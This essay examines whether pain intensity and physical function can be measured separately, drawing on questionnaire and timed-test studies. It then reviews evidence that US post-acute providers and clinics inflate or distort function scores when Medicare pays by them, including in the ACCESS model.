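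The Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale adds a short description to each point on a numerical scale, along with faces and traffic-light colours. At 2 the patient notices the pain but it doesn't interfere with activities, at 5 it interrupts some of them, and at 8 it is hard to do anything. Four extra questions cover activity, sleep, mood and stress. The descriptions make it easier to compare one patient's 5 with another's, but they also build function into what had been a rating of intensity. Someone who gets on with her work despite severe pain has to decide whether to rate how intense the pain is or how much it limits her activities.

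In *When it comes to pain, function matters*, Myshko (2026) reports the case for such tools from Akshar Rambachan, a hospital doctor and researcher in San Francisco. His team found that nurses use the 0–10 scale inequitably across groups of patients. He also thinks the number gives doctors little guidance when a patient has sickle cell disease or has taken opioids for a long time. He wants hospitals to use function scores together with the number because he considers it important both to lower a patient's pain from an 8 to a 4 and to get her out of bed. The VA has introduced the Defense and Veterans scale throughout its health system, which shows that a large organisation can do so, but not that patients do better. It's also unclear whether new tools would make care fairer, because a nurse who doubts some patients' numbers may also doubt their accounts of what they can't do.

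Rambachan's other suggestion, the Functional Pain Scale, combines function with tolerability on a scale from 0 to 5. Tolerable pain scores 1 if it prevents no activities and 2 if it prevents some. Intolerable pain scores 3 if the patient can still read, watch television or use the phone, 4 if she can't, and 5 if the pain stops her from speaking.

Australian hospitals use the Functional Activity Score, for which a nurse watches the patient try something she needs to do to recover, such as coughing after an abdominal operation or bending a new knee, instead of asking her to rate her pain. The nurse records an A if pain doesn't limit her, a B if it limits her somewhat and a C if it stops her from completing the task. A patient who rates her pain 3 while lying still may score a C when she tries to cough. She needs more pain relief despite her low pain rating, because people who can't cough after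 an operation are more likely to get pneumonia.

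## Whether pain and function can be measured separately

Clinics that treat chronic pain mostly have to rely on patients' own reports of how well they function, whereas a nurse can see whether a patient manages to cough. A patient who hurts a lot may describe everything as harder. If function scores largely repeat the pain rating, switching to them changes very little.

### One factor in the PEG

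Krebs and colleagues ran a principal components analysis on the PEG's three answers, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between patients. A single combination accounted for 66% of the variance in the Indianapolis sample and 81% among the California veterans.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because three uncorrelated questions would already give 33%. If every pair of answers has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 2r)/3, so 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and 81% to about 0.7. Based on the published reliability figures for Indianapolis, the two interference ratings correlated at about 0.60 with each other, while the pain rating correlated at about 0.48 with activity and 0.41 with enjoyment.

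Patients who rated their pain high tended to rate interference high too, but the three questions needn't measure the same thing. Schoolchildren's height, weight and shoe size would also produce one strong factor, even though shoe size is a poor substitute for weight. Three questions are too few to reveal a separate pain factor, since only one is about intensity.

The full BPI gives a better test, because it has several questions each on pain severity and interference. The two scales correlated at 0.58 in Indianapolis and 0.75 among the veterans. *Multimodal prediction of pain and functional outcomes* reports a correlation of 0.70 in patients awaiting knee replacement. Knowing the severity of a patient's pain shrinks the typical error in predicting her interference score to √(1 − r²) of what it would otherwise be, so a correlation of 0.58 reduces the error by only 19%, and one of 0.75 by 34%.

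Krebs and colleagues also compared both BPI scales with other measures. If severity and interference were the same thing, the two columns below would be nearly identical.

| Correlation with | BPI severity | BPI interference |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic Pain Grade, intensity (Indianapolis) | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Chronic Pain Grade, disability (Indianapolis) | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Trouble managing four activities unaided (veterans) | 0.47 | 0.55 |
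| Distress from pain (veterans) | 0.78 | 0.72 |

In Indianapolis, BPI severity correlated much more strongly with the Chronic Pain Grade's intensity scale than with its disability scale. BPI interference correlated more strongly with disability than with intensity, but only by 0.09. Patients therefore seem to distinguish to some extent between how much they hurt and how much pain limits them. But the interference and disability questions are both about what pain prevents, so similar wording explains some of the 0.71 correlation between them. Interference was only slightly more closely related than severity to whether the veterans said they could manage everyday activities without help.

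### Questions that ask the patient to blame pain

Interference questions ask how much pain limits a patient's activities, so someone with no pain has to answer 0, even if she can't climb the stairs. The many veterans without pain therefore raise the correlation between severity and interference, but their answers don't show how closely the two are related in people who have pain.

The same logic applies to scores after treatment. Suppose an injection completely relieves the pain in a man's hip, but the muscles around it are still weak and he walks no further than before. His interference score should fall to 0 because pain no longer limits him, but a questionnaire about difficulty walking would still show a problem.

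A patient's pain interference rating can also fall without any improvement in function. Multimodal programmes teach patients that pain need not stop them from being active. A patient who accepts this may decide that fear, rather than pain, keeps her at home. She might then rate interference lower even though she goes out no more than before.

A questionnaire can avoid some of this by not mentioning pain. On the Lower Extremity Functional Scale (LEFS), patients rate how difficult they find 20 activities that involve the legs. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 80, and higher totals mean less difficulty. A common alternative for arthritis of the hip or knee, the Western Ontario and McMaster Universities Osteoarthritis Index (WOMAC), has separate sections on pain and physical function. In the pain section, patients rate how much activities such as walking and using the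 stairs hurt, and in the function section they rate how hard many of the same activities are.

The WOMAC's pain and function sections correlated 0.80 in the patients awaiting knee replacement. Stratford, Kennedy and Clarke (2018), in *Confounding pain and function*, write that earlier studies had found that the WOMAC could not measure pain and function separately, but had not found this problem with the LEFS. A clinic that wants to track function separately from pain therefore has a reason to avoid questions that combine them.

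### Questionnaires and timed tests after joint replacement

Replacing an arthritic knee or hip relieves arthritis pain but temporarily weakens the leg. For a few weeks, pain may therefore improve while walking ability gets worse, so researchers can see whether questionnaire scores change with pain or with walking ability.

Stevens-Lapsley, Schenkman and Dayton (2011), in *Comparison of Self-Reported Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score to Performance Measures*, examined 39 patients two weeks before a knee replacement and one, three and six months after it. The patients filled in a knee questionnaire with five scales, including pain and daily activities. They also completed a six-minute walk, a stair climb and the "timed up and go", in which the patient gets out of a chair, walks a short distance and back, and sits down again. The researchers also measured thigh muscle strength.

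| | One month after surgery | Three and six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire scales | Three of five better than before surgery | All five better |
| Walking, stairs, up-and-go and strength | All worse than before surgery | All better, but not by enough to matter clinically |

Changes in the daily activities score did not correlate significantly with changes in walking distance at any of the three follow-ups. Daily activities scores correlated strongly with pain scores throughout, while walking distance did not correlate with pain at all three. With only 39 patients, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily fail to reach significance, so the study can't show that walking and self-reported function are unrelated. At one month, though, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which is stronger evidence that they differ.

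Mizner, Petterson and colleagues (2010) found a similar result in a larger study, *Measuring Functional Improvement after Total Knee Arthroplasty*, which tested 100 patients before surgery and one and twelve months after it. According to LER Magazine's *Good to go?*, many patients rated their function as improved at one month even if they couldn't put weight on the leg and needed aids to walk and climb stairs. They may have been comparing themselves with what they expected so soon after surgery, or feeling relieved that the old pain had gone.

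In *Quantifying Self-Report Measures' Overestimation of Mobility Scores Postarthroplasty* (2010), Stratford, Kennedy and colleagues estimated how much questionnaires overstate patients' mobility after hip or knee replacement. They compared questionnaire scores before and after surgery with six-minute walk distances and up-and-go times. Nine to thirteen weeks after surgery, patients rated their function better than their mobility would have predicted, based on how the two were related before surgery. The difference on the LEFS was about 11 points for knees and 13 for hips, and on the WOMAC function scale it was about 12 for knees and 19 for hips.

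If a woman walks 400 metres both before her knee operation and ten weeks after it, her LEFS score might still rise from 40 to 51. Stratford and colleagues note that differences of this size exceed the smallest change that matters for an individual patient. A clinic that used only the questionnaire would record an important improvement even though she moves no better. The LEFS may separate pain from function better than the WOMAC does, but it clearly doesn't separate them completely.

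Part of the explanation comes from an earlier study by Stratford and Kennedy (2006), *Performance measures were necessary to obtain a complete picture of osteoarthritic patients*. Patients rated their pain and exertion during four timed tests. The pain ratings explained WOMAC function scores better than exertion, time or distance did. LEFS scores were most closely related to pain at the first assessment, exertion at the second, and time or distance at the third. Changes in self-reported function were most closely associated with changes in pain.

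The weeks after joint surgery are unusual because few treatments for chronic pain injure the patient while relieving the pain. These studies show that self-reported function and walking ability can diverge, but not how often this happens during physiotherapy for back pain.

Self-reported function and physical tests can also disagree in people who haven't had surgery. In a study of women with arthritis in both knees, *Distinct Roles of Muscle Strength and Postural Stability*, pain and balance predicted self-reported function on the WOMAC questionnaire, while muscle strength did not. In *Gender Differences in Pain Perception and Functional Ability*, women with knee arthritis rated their pain and function worse than men did, yet walked, climbed stairs and got out of a chair about as fast. Only 13% of the participants were men, so the study could have missed a modest difference in speed.

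### What a timed test leaves out

If walking the same 400 metres now hurts less, a woman who calls walking "less difficult" is answering accurately, even if her time has not improved.

*The relationship between self‐report and performance‐related measures* questions timed tests because they capture only part of what patients report. To find out why self-reports and timed tests agree only modestly, the researchers scored each walking, stair and up-and-go test separately for time, pain and exertion. A patient who says that stairs are hard may be thinking of all three, but a stopwatch records only time. Each test also covers only one of the many activities that self-reports cover.

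Timed tests have a weaker link with pain ratings. In people with early knee arthritis, *Validity of the Osteoarthritis Research Society International (OARSI) recommended performance-based tests* reports mostly low or no correlation between the tests and pain. Only a stair test had the moderate correlation with self-reported limitations that the researchers had expected. The same paper cites a correlation of 0.33 between up-and-go times and WOMAC function scores in patients awaiting knee replacement.

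A low correlation with pain doesn't make something a good measure of function, however. The distance a patient walks also depends on her effort, fear and fitness, which may have little to do with how she manages at home. Someone whose income depends on the result, as in a functional capacity evaluation for disability benefits, has a reason to hold back. A woman who thinks that walking fast will damage her spine may cover 350 metres when she could physically manage 450. If a psychologist helps her lose that fear, she will walk further even though her strength and pain haven't changed. An athlete with severe back pain may still walk further than most other patients.

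A timed test removes the patient's opinion from the score, but pain still affects the result because it can make her slow down or stop. Clinicians want to know about some of that effect, since a patient who can't reach the bus stop because it hurts has lost a real ability.

The reasons for disagreement may also differ between groups. The OARSI paper describes evidence that younger patients tend to rate their function worse than their test results suggest, possibly because they expect more of themselves. Wilfong, Badley and colleagues (2020), in *Discordance between self-reported and performance-based function among knee osteoarthritis surgical patients*, looked for such factors in 727 people awaiting knee replacement, analysing men and women separately, and likewise people with and without obesity. If the disagreement varies by age or sex, a clinic's choice of measure could change how it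 ranks two groups of patients.

An activity monitor avoids some of these problems, because few people keep up a special effort for a whole week. But its step count doesn't measure how difficult patients find an activity, as a questionnaire can. A patient with a bad hip who lives on the third floor may climb a hundred stairs a day despite finding them very hard, and her neighbour on the ground floor may climb none even though she finds them easy.

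Random error would also weaken the agreement between questionnaires and activity monitors. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a week of step counts has a reliability of 0.8. Even if both measured the same thing, their correlation would be expected to reach only √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would see about 0.42. A weak correlation is therefore not enough to show that patients misjudge their own function.

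### How far treatment changes each score

Ballantyne and Sullivan argue that good multimodal care mainly reduces disability and distress, and that pain intensity may fall later. If treatment usually works this way, trials should find larger effects on disability than on pain.

Saragiotto, Maher and colleagues tested this in *Dispelling the myth that chronic pain is unresponsive to treatment* (2016). They searched the Cochrane reviews, a library of systematic reviews of medical treatments, for trials in chronic low back pain that measured pain and disability at the same short-term follow-up, and found 53 randomised trials with 5,801 participants. To put pain and disability on a common scale, they calculated a standardised effect for each trial, which is the difference between the treated and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

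| | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pain intensity | −0.57 | −0.68 to −0.46 |
| Disability | −0.39 | −0.48 to −0.30 |
| Difference within trials | −0.20 | −0.27 to −0.06 |

Negative numbers favour treatment, so treatment changed pain somewhat more than disability. The interval for the difference would normally be centred on −0.20 but isn't, so one of those figures may be a misprint. Saragiotto and colleagues conclude that the case against measuring pain intensity isn't based on evidence, and that researchers and clinicians should keep recording it.

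The result counts against the idea that disability improves while pain stays the same, but the effect on pain is modest. The standard deviation of average pain in the Indianapolis sample was 1.9, so an effect of 0.57 would be about 1.1 points on the 0–10 scale. For a patient who starts at the sample's average of 6.1, that is an 18% reduction, well short of the usual 30% threshold. Ballantyne and Sullivan could accept these figures and still say that most patients will continue to hurt.

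The gap between pain and disability may also come partly from the questionnaires. A standardised effect shrinks if a scale is noisy or misses small improvements, and a checklist like the Roland questionnaire misses many of them. But the Oswestry index contains a question about pain, which would push its results closer to the pain results.

Saragiotto and colleagues also say that the data contradict the assumption that psychological therapies reduce disability but not pain. An average that combines different kinds of treatment can't establish this claim, which needs separate results for the psychological trials.

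In *Treatment for pain versus disability*, the PainScience writer Ingraham infers from the review that relieving pain is the shortest path to relieving disability. That might be true, but the effect sizes don't show it. Average pain and disability could both improve in a trial because the patients who hurt less also became less disabled, or because half the patients had less pain and the other half had less disability. Even if the same patients improved in both, the averages wouldn't show which improvement led to the other.

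### Whether pain or function improves first

Patients who defend pain relief often say they need it before they can do more, while supporters of functional goals expect activity to increase first. Measuring pain and function only at the start and end of treatment can't show which improved first.

*Physical function estimates change in pain following IIPT among children* (Seth, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. The study included 309 young people, with an average age of 16, who had spent about four weeks in intensive inpatient rehabilitation at one of two American hospitals. The programmes combined exercise, occupational therapy, psychological treatment and meditation. Pain relief was not the main aim, and staff generally didn't ask about pain, to avoid drawing attention to it.

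The average pain rating nevertheless fell from 6.8 to 4.0, and the LEFS score rose from 35.9 to 64.6. The young people also rated how well they could do five activities that mattered to them, and the average rose from 3.6 to 7.5 out of 10.

People who reported larger gains in function generally reported larger falls in pain. The correlation was 0.47 for leg function, 0.36 for the chosen activities and 0.32 for arm function. Improvement in leg function correlated about as strongly with pain relief (0.47) as with improvement in the chosen activities (0.48). These answers suggest that different measures of function are hardly more closely related to each other than to pain.

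A correlation of 0.47 still leaves about 78% of the variation in pain relief unexplained. Pain fell by less than 30% in 122 of the 309 participants, although the group's function improved a great deal overall. A clinic that measured only function would probably have missed how little pain relief many of those young people had.

Seth and colleagues suggest that improving function may relieve pain. Their figures would look the same if less pain had made activity easier, or if better sleep had helped with both. The study had no comparison group, and 119 of the 446 people treated lacked a pain rating from admission or discharge. All the scores were self-reported, so a teenager who was cheerful about going home might have rated everything more favourably, and one who had learned not to dwell on pain might have rated it lower for that reason alone.

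The joint replacement studies show the order in which patients improved. A month after a knee operation, patients reported improvement on most of the questionnaire but still walked worse than before the operation. By the third month, they walked better than before it. Fordyce's early patients, by contrast, became more active before anyone had relieved their pain, although those were case histories. The order may depend on the treatment. An operation that removes the source of pain can help with pain first, while a programme of gradually longer walks is bound to change walking first.

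For treatments in between, researchers would need to measure pain and function repeatedly during treatment to see whether a patient whose pain eases one week does more the next, and whether a patient who does more one week has less pain the next. They would have to compare each patient's weeks with one another, because comparing different patients mainly shows that those with less pain are more active.

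Even when pain clearly improves before function, the relief may not have caused the improvement in function. A pain rating can drop overnight, but rebuilding muscle and stamina takes weeks, so pain would often improve first even if neither affected the other.

### Which score predicts what people do

If pain interference and pain intensity were the same thing, interference should predict behaviour no better than intensity does. The best recent evidence comes from people with drug, alcohol or tobacco problems, whose behaviour researchers track because they are interested in the behaviour itself.

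Hurley, Shilling and colleagues (2026), in *Pain assessment tools in patients with substance use disorders*, reviewed 96 studies with 25,872 participants. In the studies that directly compared pain interference and pain intensity as predictors of outcomes related to substance use, interference more often had the stronger association. They argue that this makes sense because relapse, staying in treatment and returning to work are all behaviour, and interference is closer to behaviour than an intensity rating is. They want future trials to treat interference and function as main outcomes.

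The evidence for this is still thin. Hurley and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They did not pool the results or plan the comparison as a main outcome. Only 35 of the 96 studies measured interference, and only eight measured physical function. About half the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time, and many did little to control for other explanations.

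A depressed man may say that pain has ruined his enjoyment of life, and he may also be more likely to relapse. His interference score would then predict relapse partly because it reflects his depression. Hurley and colleagues describe interference as combining sensation, emotion and the effect on daily life, and they suspect that pain, craving and low mood overlap more in people with addictions than in other pain patients.

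Interference scores can therefore be more useful than intensity scores, even though they don't measure function alone. They may be good enough for a clinician who wants to know which patients are struggling. They are less suitable for an insurer deciding how much to pay a clinic for improving function, because a score could fall due to better function, less pain or a better mood.

### A trial that could settle it

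Correlations can't show whether pain and function can be measured separately, because the two affect each other and patients report on both. A stronger test would be to change pain and activity separately and see which scores respond. Researchers could recruit inactive people with chronic back pain and randomise each of them twice, first to a painkiller or a placebo, and then to a programme of gradually increasing activity or the same number of sessions on something unrelated. This produces four groups, including one that gets both treatments and one that gets neither.

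Every participant would wear an activity monitor throughout. Each week they would rate their pain, how much it interfered with their activities, and how difficult they found a list of tasks. A tester who didn't know their treatment would time their walking at the start and after one, three and six months, and would record their pain and exertion during each walk. The most informative outcomes would be these:

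| What happens | If interference mainly measures function | If interference mainly repeats pain |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers pain, but steps and walking don't change | Interference stays the same | Interference falls |
| The programme increases steps and walking, but pain doesn't change | Interference falls | Interference stays the same |

If the drug lowered pain and people also walked more, the first row wouldn't apply. But that result would support the patients who say relief has to come first, especially if the weekly records showed pain falling before activity rose. The researchers could also randomly assign half the participants to questions that mention pain and half to questions that don't. Any difference in the drug's measured effect between the two groups would show how much the wording matters.

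The drug comparison would be more trustworthy, because participants would know whether they were in the activity programme and this might affect how they rated themselves. The researchers would need just over 200 people to finish the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39, the average for disability in the back pain trials. To claim that a score had stayed the same, they would need to rule out an effect half that size, which would take about four times as many people. Six months is a sensible minimum length, since the knee patients' questionnaire and timed test results had changed in opposite directions at one month but in the same direction by three months.

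## When clinics and hospitals are paid by function scores

Even a score that measured function well could become unreliable once a provider's income depended on it. The fullest evidence comes from American rehabilitation hospitals, nursing facilities and home health agencies. They look after people recovering from a stroke, an operation or a serious illness, and their staff score how much help each patient needs with activities such as eating and walking. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, spent about $60 billion on this "post-acute" care in 2017. The evidence applies only in part to pain clinics, which mostly use questionnaires that patients fill in.

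### Why a low score at admission pays

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on what Medicare should pay. *Evaluating patient functional assessment data reported by post-acute care providers* (Carter and Tabor, 2019), a presentation to the commission's members, described two incentives. Medicare pays more for patients who need more help, so a provider earns more by recording low function at admission. Medicare also judges providers on how much their patients improve, which rewards a low score at admission and a high one at discharge.

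A small change in a function score can change the payment substantially. According to MedPAC's *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019), a nursing facility received 20% more for some patients on intensive therapy if staff recorded that they needed "limited assistance" with one activity instead of "supervision". The difference may be whether a nurse steadied the patient's arm or just stood beside her. The score is also hard to check afterwards, because medical records often support a diagnosis or the amount of therapy given but not the level of function. Medicare was not auditing these assessments in 2018, according to Carter and Tabor's *Evaluating patient functional assessment data used in Medicare payment and quality measurement* (2018).

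### The same patient scored twice

Because MedPAC's analysts had no independent measure of how well patients functioned, they looked at patients who went straight from one provider to another. The first provider scores the patient at discharge, and the second does so again at admission. The two scores should usually agree if they are no more than three days apart.

Each kind of provider used its own form, so the analysts assigned points to the answers on eating, transferring (for example from bed to chair), using the toilet and walking. They added up each patient's points, on a scale from 0 (total dependence) to 50 (complete independence), and sorted patients into five levels. The table uses 2017 data to compare the second provider's score with the first one's.

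| Move | Two or more levels lower | One lower | Same | One higher | Two or more higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospital to nursing facility | 21% | 37% | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| Rehabilitation hospital to home health agency | 66% | 26% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Nursing facility to home health agency | 26% | 40% | 26% | 7% | 1% |

The first row is the fairest test because on both forms, staff were supposed to record the patient at her most dependent. If they were disagreeing honestly, about as many patients should have scored higher as lower on arrival at the nursing facility, but 58% scored lower and only 10% scored higher. The home health results are even harder to explain. Agencies recorded what the patient could do on one day, while hospitals recorded her worst performance over three days, so the agencies' scores should have been higher if anything.

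We can't tell from these figures whether the hospital scored the patient too high, the nursing facility scored the patient too low, or both. Part of the gap may also have innocent explanations. A frail person may do worse after a tiring move to an unfamiliar building. A patient who leaves hospital in the top level can only stay there or drop, so random error would lower more scores than it raised if many patients left near the top. The nursing facility also watched for seven days instead of three, so it had more chances to see a bad day. MedPAC thought the different observation periods could explain some of the gap but not all of it.

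The analysts repeated the comparison with newer questions that were identical in both places and affected quality ratings but not payment. Patients moving from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility still scored lower 44% of the time and higher about 10% of the time. The imbalance was smaller than before but still large, which suggests that a provider's reputation may be enough to bias its scores.

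### Stroke patients and home health patients

An earlier MedPAC analysis ranked rehabilitation hospitals by their profit margin on Medicare patients in 2013 and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. It used a 91-point motor score, on which higher is better.

| Average motor score at admission | Least profitable hospitals | Most profitable hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke with paralysis | 29.2 | 24.6 |
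| Stroke without paralysis | 35.3 | 29.0 |

In the most profitable hospitals, stroke patients without paralysis scored about the same as paralysed patients in the least profitable ones. Other things being equal, Medicare would pay the same for both, although the patients without paralysis had stays that were more than two days shorter on average. Patients at the most profitable hospitals had also been less severely ill during the hospital stay before rehabilitation, so it is odd that they arrived more disabled. Some industry representatives attributed the difference to staff training, while others said some hospitals score with the payment system in mind. Both could be true, and a hospital that trains staff to record every limitation would earn more without lying.

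Home health agencies reported that more of their patients improved at bathing, walking and getting in and out of bed between 2014 and 2017. Over those years, the share of patients who went into hospital stayed about the same and emergency visits rose slightly. Other studies have linked better function to fewer hospital stays, though it doesn't always prevent them. An agency can also influence its own scores much more easily than it can influence hospital bills. An evaluation of a scheme that paid agencies partly by results found that reported function improved most in the states where taking part was compulsory. Patients' experience of care and Medicare's spending showed little or no such improvement.

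### Evidence that the scores are not worthless

Not every study has found inflated scores. MedPAC cites a study of nursing facilities that found strong signs of unnecessary therapy but none that staff had rated patients' function lower than it was. Until 2019 these facilities could earn more by providing more minutes of therapy, so they had less reason to change function scores. The share of days in the highest therapy group rose from 8% in 2000 to 62% in 2017.

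Medicare then stopped basing payment on therapy minutes. David Grabowski, a Harvard health policy researcher and MedPAC member, told McKnight's, a trade publication, that therapy fell sharply afterward while the needs that facilities recorded "went way up". Hospital claims showed little sign of greater need, so he thought much of the rise was upcoding, meaning that staff recorded patients as needier than they were. His comment is an informed opinion about early research and doesn't measure how much of the rise was false, but it fits the idea that providers change whichever number is easiest to change.

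Kerber, Skolarus and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Medicare Rehabilitation Functional Assessments in Routine Care*, tested the scores more directly. They compared the staff's discharge scores for 1,036 older people who had finished rehabilitation with scores from interviews for a national research study within the next 90 days. The correlation was 0.63, or 0.66 when the two were within 30 days of each other. On average, the staff's scores were slightly lower than the interview scores, which does not suggest that providers were exaggerating at discharge, though the research scale also ran a little higher at the top.

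This is good evidence that the scores contain real information, but it doesn't rule out gaming by providers. The correlation would stay the same if every hospital added five points to every patient's score. The study also had no admission scores, which are the ones that set payment, and only 27 people came from rehabilitation hospitals. The research scores were self-reports too, so they may have had their own errors. Kerber and colleagues recommend the data for some kinds of research, where nobody's income depends on an individual score.

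### The search for a measure nobody can game

Leaving function out of Medicare's payment formula would avoid the problem, but it would also reward providers for turning away patients who need more help, because those patients cost more to treat. *Evaluating Potential Proxies for Patient Functional Status* (Garrett, Wissoker and Skopec, 2023), a report written for MedPAC in 2021, looks for a substitute for function scores in the bills and records that Medicare already holds.

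They simulated payments for 2.9 million stays (including periods of home health care) under a proposed formula for all four kinds of post-acute provider. They then added hundreds of diagnosis groups and combinations of conditions that tend to go with poor function. In a separate version, they tried signs of frailty, such as falls and wheelchair dependence. The team ruled out some other indicators in advance. For example, paying more for patients who get a wheelchair or a hospital bed at home would give providers a reason to order them.

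| Payment for every $100 of cost | Lowest-functioning patients | Highest-functioning patients |
|---|---|---|
| Formula without function | $103 | $135 |
| Formula with the best substitutes | $106 | $131 |
| Formula with recorded function scores | $110 | $110 |

The substitutes barely helped. Even with more than 600 predictors, the model explained only about a fifth of the variation in recorded function. The last row looks perfect only because the formula uses the same scores that define the groups. If providers have distorted those scores, the payments are wrong, and the table can't show the error. Garrett and colleagues conclude that policymakers must accept either the risk of gaming or large differences in profit that encourage providers to avoid some patients.

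MedPAC's position changed accordingly. In 2019, Carter and Tabor concluded that Medicare should not use these scores to adjust payments. MedPAC (2023) later wrote that a combined payment system would probably need to include function, and that Medicare would have to deal with the "inevitable bias" in how providers record it.

### Medicare's hip and knee measure

If staff can distort the scores they give, Medicare could ask the patients instead, as it already does for planned hip and knee replacements. Hospitals must give these patients a short questionnaire in the three months before the operation and again about a year after. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A hip replacement counts as a success if the patient's score rises by at least 22 points, and a knee replacement if it rises by at least 20.

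Here are two knee patients who end up in the same condition:

| | Before | After | Gain | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 50 | 68 | 18 | No |
| Henry | 47 | 68 | 21 | Yes |

No score falls between 47 and 50 on this questionnaire, so Grace would have counted as a success if one of her answers before the operation had been one step worse, such as "severe" instead of "moderate" pain on the stairs. A low starting score makes the target easier to reach, as an easy goal does in goal attainment scaling. A patient who starts above 80 can't count as a success. That may discourage some unnecessary operations, but it also gives hospitals a reason to prefer patients who describe themselves as badly off.

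The knee questionnaire also measures more than function. Four of its seven questions are about pain, one is about stiffness and only two are about daily activities. A hospital can therefore do well on it mainly by relieving pain, which is why most people have the operation.

The financial penalty is for missing data, not for poor results. A hospital must return complete questionnaires from before and after surgery for at least 50% of eligible patients. If it doesn't, it loses a quarter of that year's increase in its Medicare payment rates, so a 3% rise becomes 2.25%. Medicare also publishes success rates, so hospitals still have a reason to want good results.

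Under a 50% rule, a hospital's reported success rate can differ widely from its true rate. If a hospital replaces knees in 200 patients and 120 improve enough, its true success rate is 60%, but it needs complete questionnaires from only 100 patients. If those 100 are a random sample, it will report about 60%. If staff call patients who did well repeatedly and give up quickly on the rest, it could report 100%. If the patients who didn't improve enough are the most eager to reply, it could report as little as 20%. Medicare adjusts for differences between patients who reply and those who don't, but only for characteristics it has on record, and it doesn't know how the missing patients' knees turned out.

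### The ACCESS model

Medicare's newest experiment, the ACCESS model, comes much closer to paying pain clinics for function. It began in July 2026 and pays organisations a fixed annual amount to manage a patient's chronic condition. One track covers musculoskeletal pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*.

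The clinic chooses a questionnaire that suits the site of the pain and has to use the same one throughout the year:

| Site of pain | Questionnaire | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | PROMIS Pain Interference and PROMIS Physical Function | 2 points on each |
| Lower back | Oswestry Disability Index | 8 points out of 100 |
| Neck | Neck Disability Index | 8 points out of 50 |
| Shoulder, arm or hand | QuickDASH, an 11-question disability scale | 10 points out of 100 |
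| Hip or knee | The same questionnaires that Medicare uses for joint replacement | 10 points out of 100 |

Patients also rate their pain from 0 to 10, and the rating must not rise by more than two points. At the end, they answer one question about how much they have changed overall. The clinic has to submit the answer but gets credit whatever the patient says.

ACCESS therefore makes function and interference the target and uses pain intensity only as a limit. Among the invented patients scored earlier, Edward would count as a success because his Oswestry score fell from 46 to 30. Dina would not, because her Oswestry score improved by only 4 points, even though her pain fell from 8 to 5. Someone whose pain rose from 6 to 8 could still count as a success.

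The maximum payment is $180 per patient for the year. Medicare pays $144 of it and the patient owes $36, which the clinic may waive. Medicare holds back half of its share, $72, until the year ends. To earn the full $72, the clinic must get at least 50% of its patients to their targets. Medicare can also cut the payment if too many patients get similar care from somebody else.

CMS has built in several safeguards:

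- Patients who drop out or can't be reached stay in the calculation as failures. If 20 out of 100 disappear, the clinic needs 50 successes from the remaining 80. That removes the incentive to lose touch with patients who are doing badly.
- Every target depends on the patient's own starting score, so a clinic has less reason to turn away people who start out badly disabled.
- Clinics have to submit scores every quarter as well. These don't affect success, but CMS can use them to look for suspicious patterns.
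- CMS plans to publish each clinic's results, adjusted for the kinds of patients it treats.

Meeting the targets is weak evidence that a particular patient is better. If each PROMIS scale has a reliability of 0.9, a patient whose health hasn't changed has about a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 points on a given scale through measurement error alone. Her chance of doing so on both scales is between one in ten and one in three, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. Clinics can also recruit patients without a referral, so some people will sign up during a flare-up and improve anyway. ACCESS has no untreated group for comparison.

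The choice of questionnaire matters too. Eight points is 16% of the neck scale but only 8% of the back scale, and a clinic that finds the neck target too hard can use PROMIS instead. The clinic can also submit a final score up to 180 days before the end of the year, and later worsening doesn't cancel the success, which is odd for a condition that goes up and down. CMS will see that worsening only if the clinic keeps treating the patient.

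A clinic that has reached 50% also earns nothing extra for helping more patients. That leaves room for patients who can't improve, but it also lets a clinic do well financially by concentrating on the half who are easier to help. Spread over the 25 one-hour sessions of the graded activity programme described earlier, the $180 payment would come to only $7.20 a session. CMS lets clinics decide how often to contact patients, so the price probably favours apps and short check-ins over the team-based programmes that most supporters of functional goals have in mind.

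The first patients can't record a final score until early January 2027, and their first full year ends the following July. Until then, nobody can know whether ACCESS helps patients function better or only raises their scores.

### Paying for the size of the gain

The hip and knee measure and ACCESS both use thresholds, so a gain of 18 points may not count at all while a gain of 21 counts in full. An alternative is to pay for the health gain itself, which the health economist Luigi Siciliani and colleagues examined in 2026.

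Paying for each point of improvement would deal with some of the problems above. A clinic would earn more for every patient it helped, including those who had no hope of reaching a threshold and those who had already passed it. Measurement error would also matter less. If the clinic also lost money when scores fell, errors in either direction would roughly cancel out across many patients. They don't cancel out with a threshold, because the clinic earns money when a patient crosses it by luck but loses no more on a patient who gets worse than on one who stays the same.

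But paying by the point also rewards clinics for false points, which raise the score without improving the patient's function. Suppose the first point of real improvement costs a clinic $2 per patient, the second $4, the third $6 and so on. If Medicare pays $20 a point, the clinic will stop after the tenth, which costs $20. Now suppose the clinic can also raise scores by coaching patients, at a cost in effort and risk of $4 for the first false point, $8 for the second and so on. It will add five false points. Medicare will then pay $300 for a 15-point gain, although the patient has really improved by 10 points.

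Raising the price to $40 would increase both kinds of points, to 20 real and 10 false. At the original price, audits that doubled the cost of cheating would cut the false points from five to two. These figures are invented, and many clinicians would neither cheat nor stop helping a patient because the next point was unprofitable. Still, the example suggests that payers should check scores more carefully when more money depends on them.

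### Four kinds of gaming and their remedies

Providers can improve their function scores in at least four ways without improving patients' health, and a remedy for one may not work for the others.

| Kind | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| False recording | A nurse records "needs help" for a patient who managed alone | Audits, a second assessor, asking the patient |
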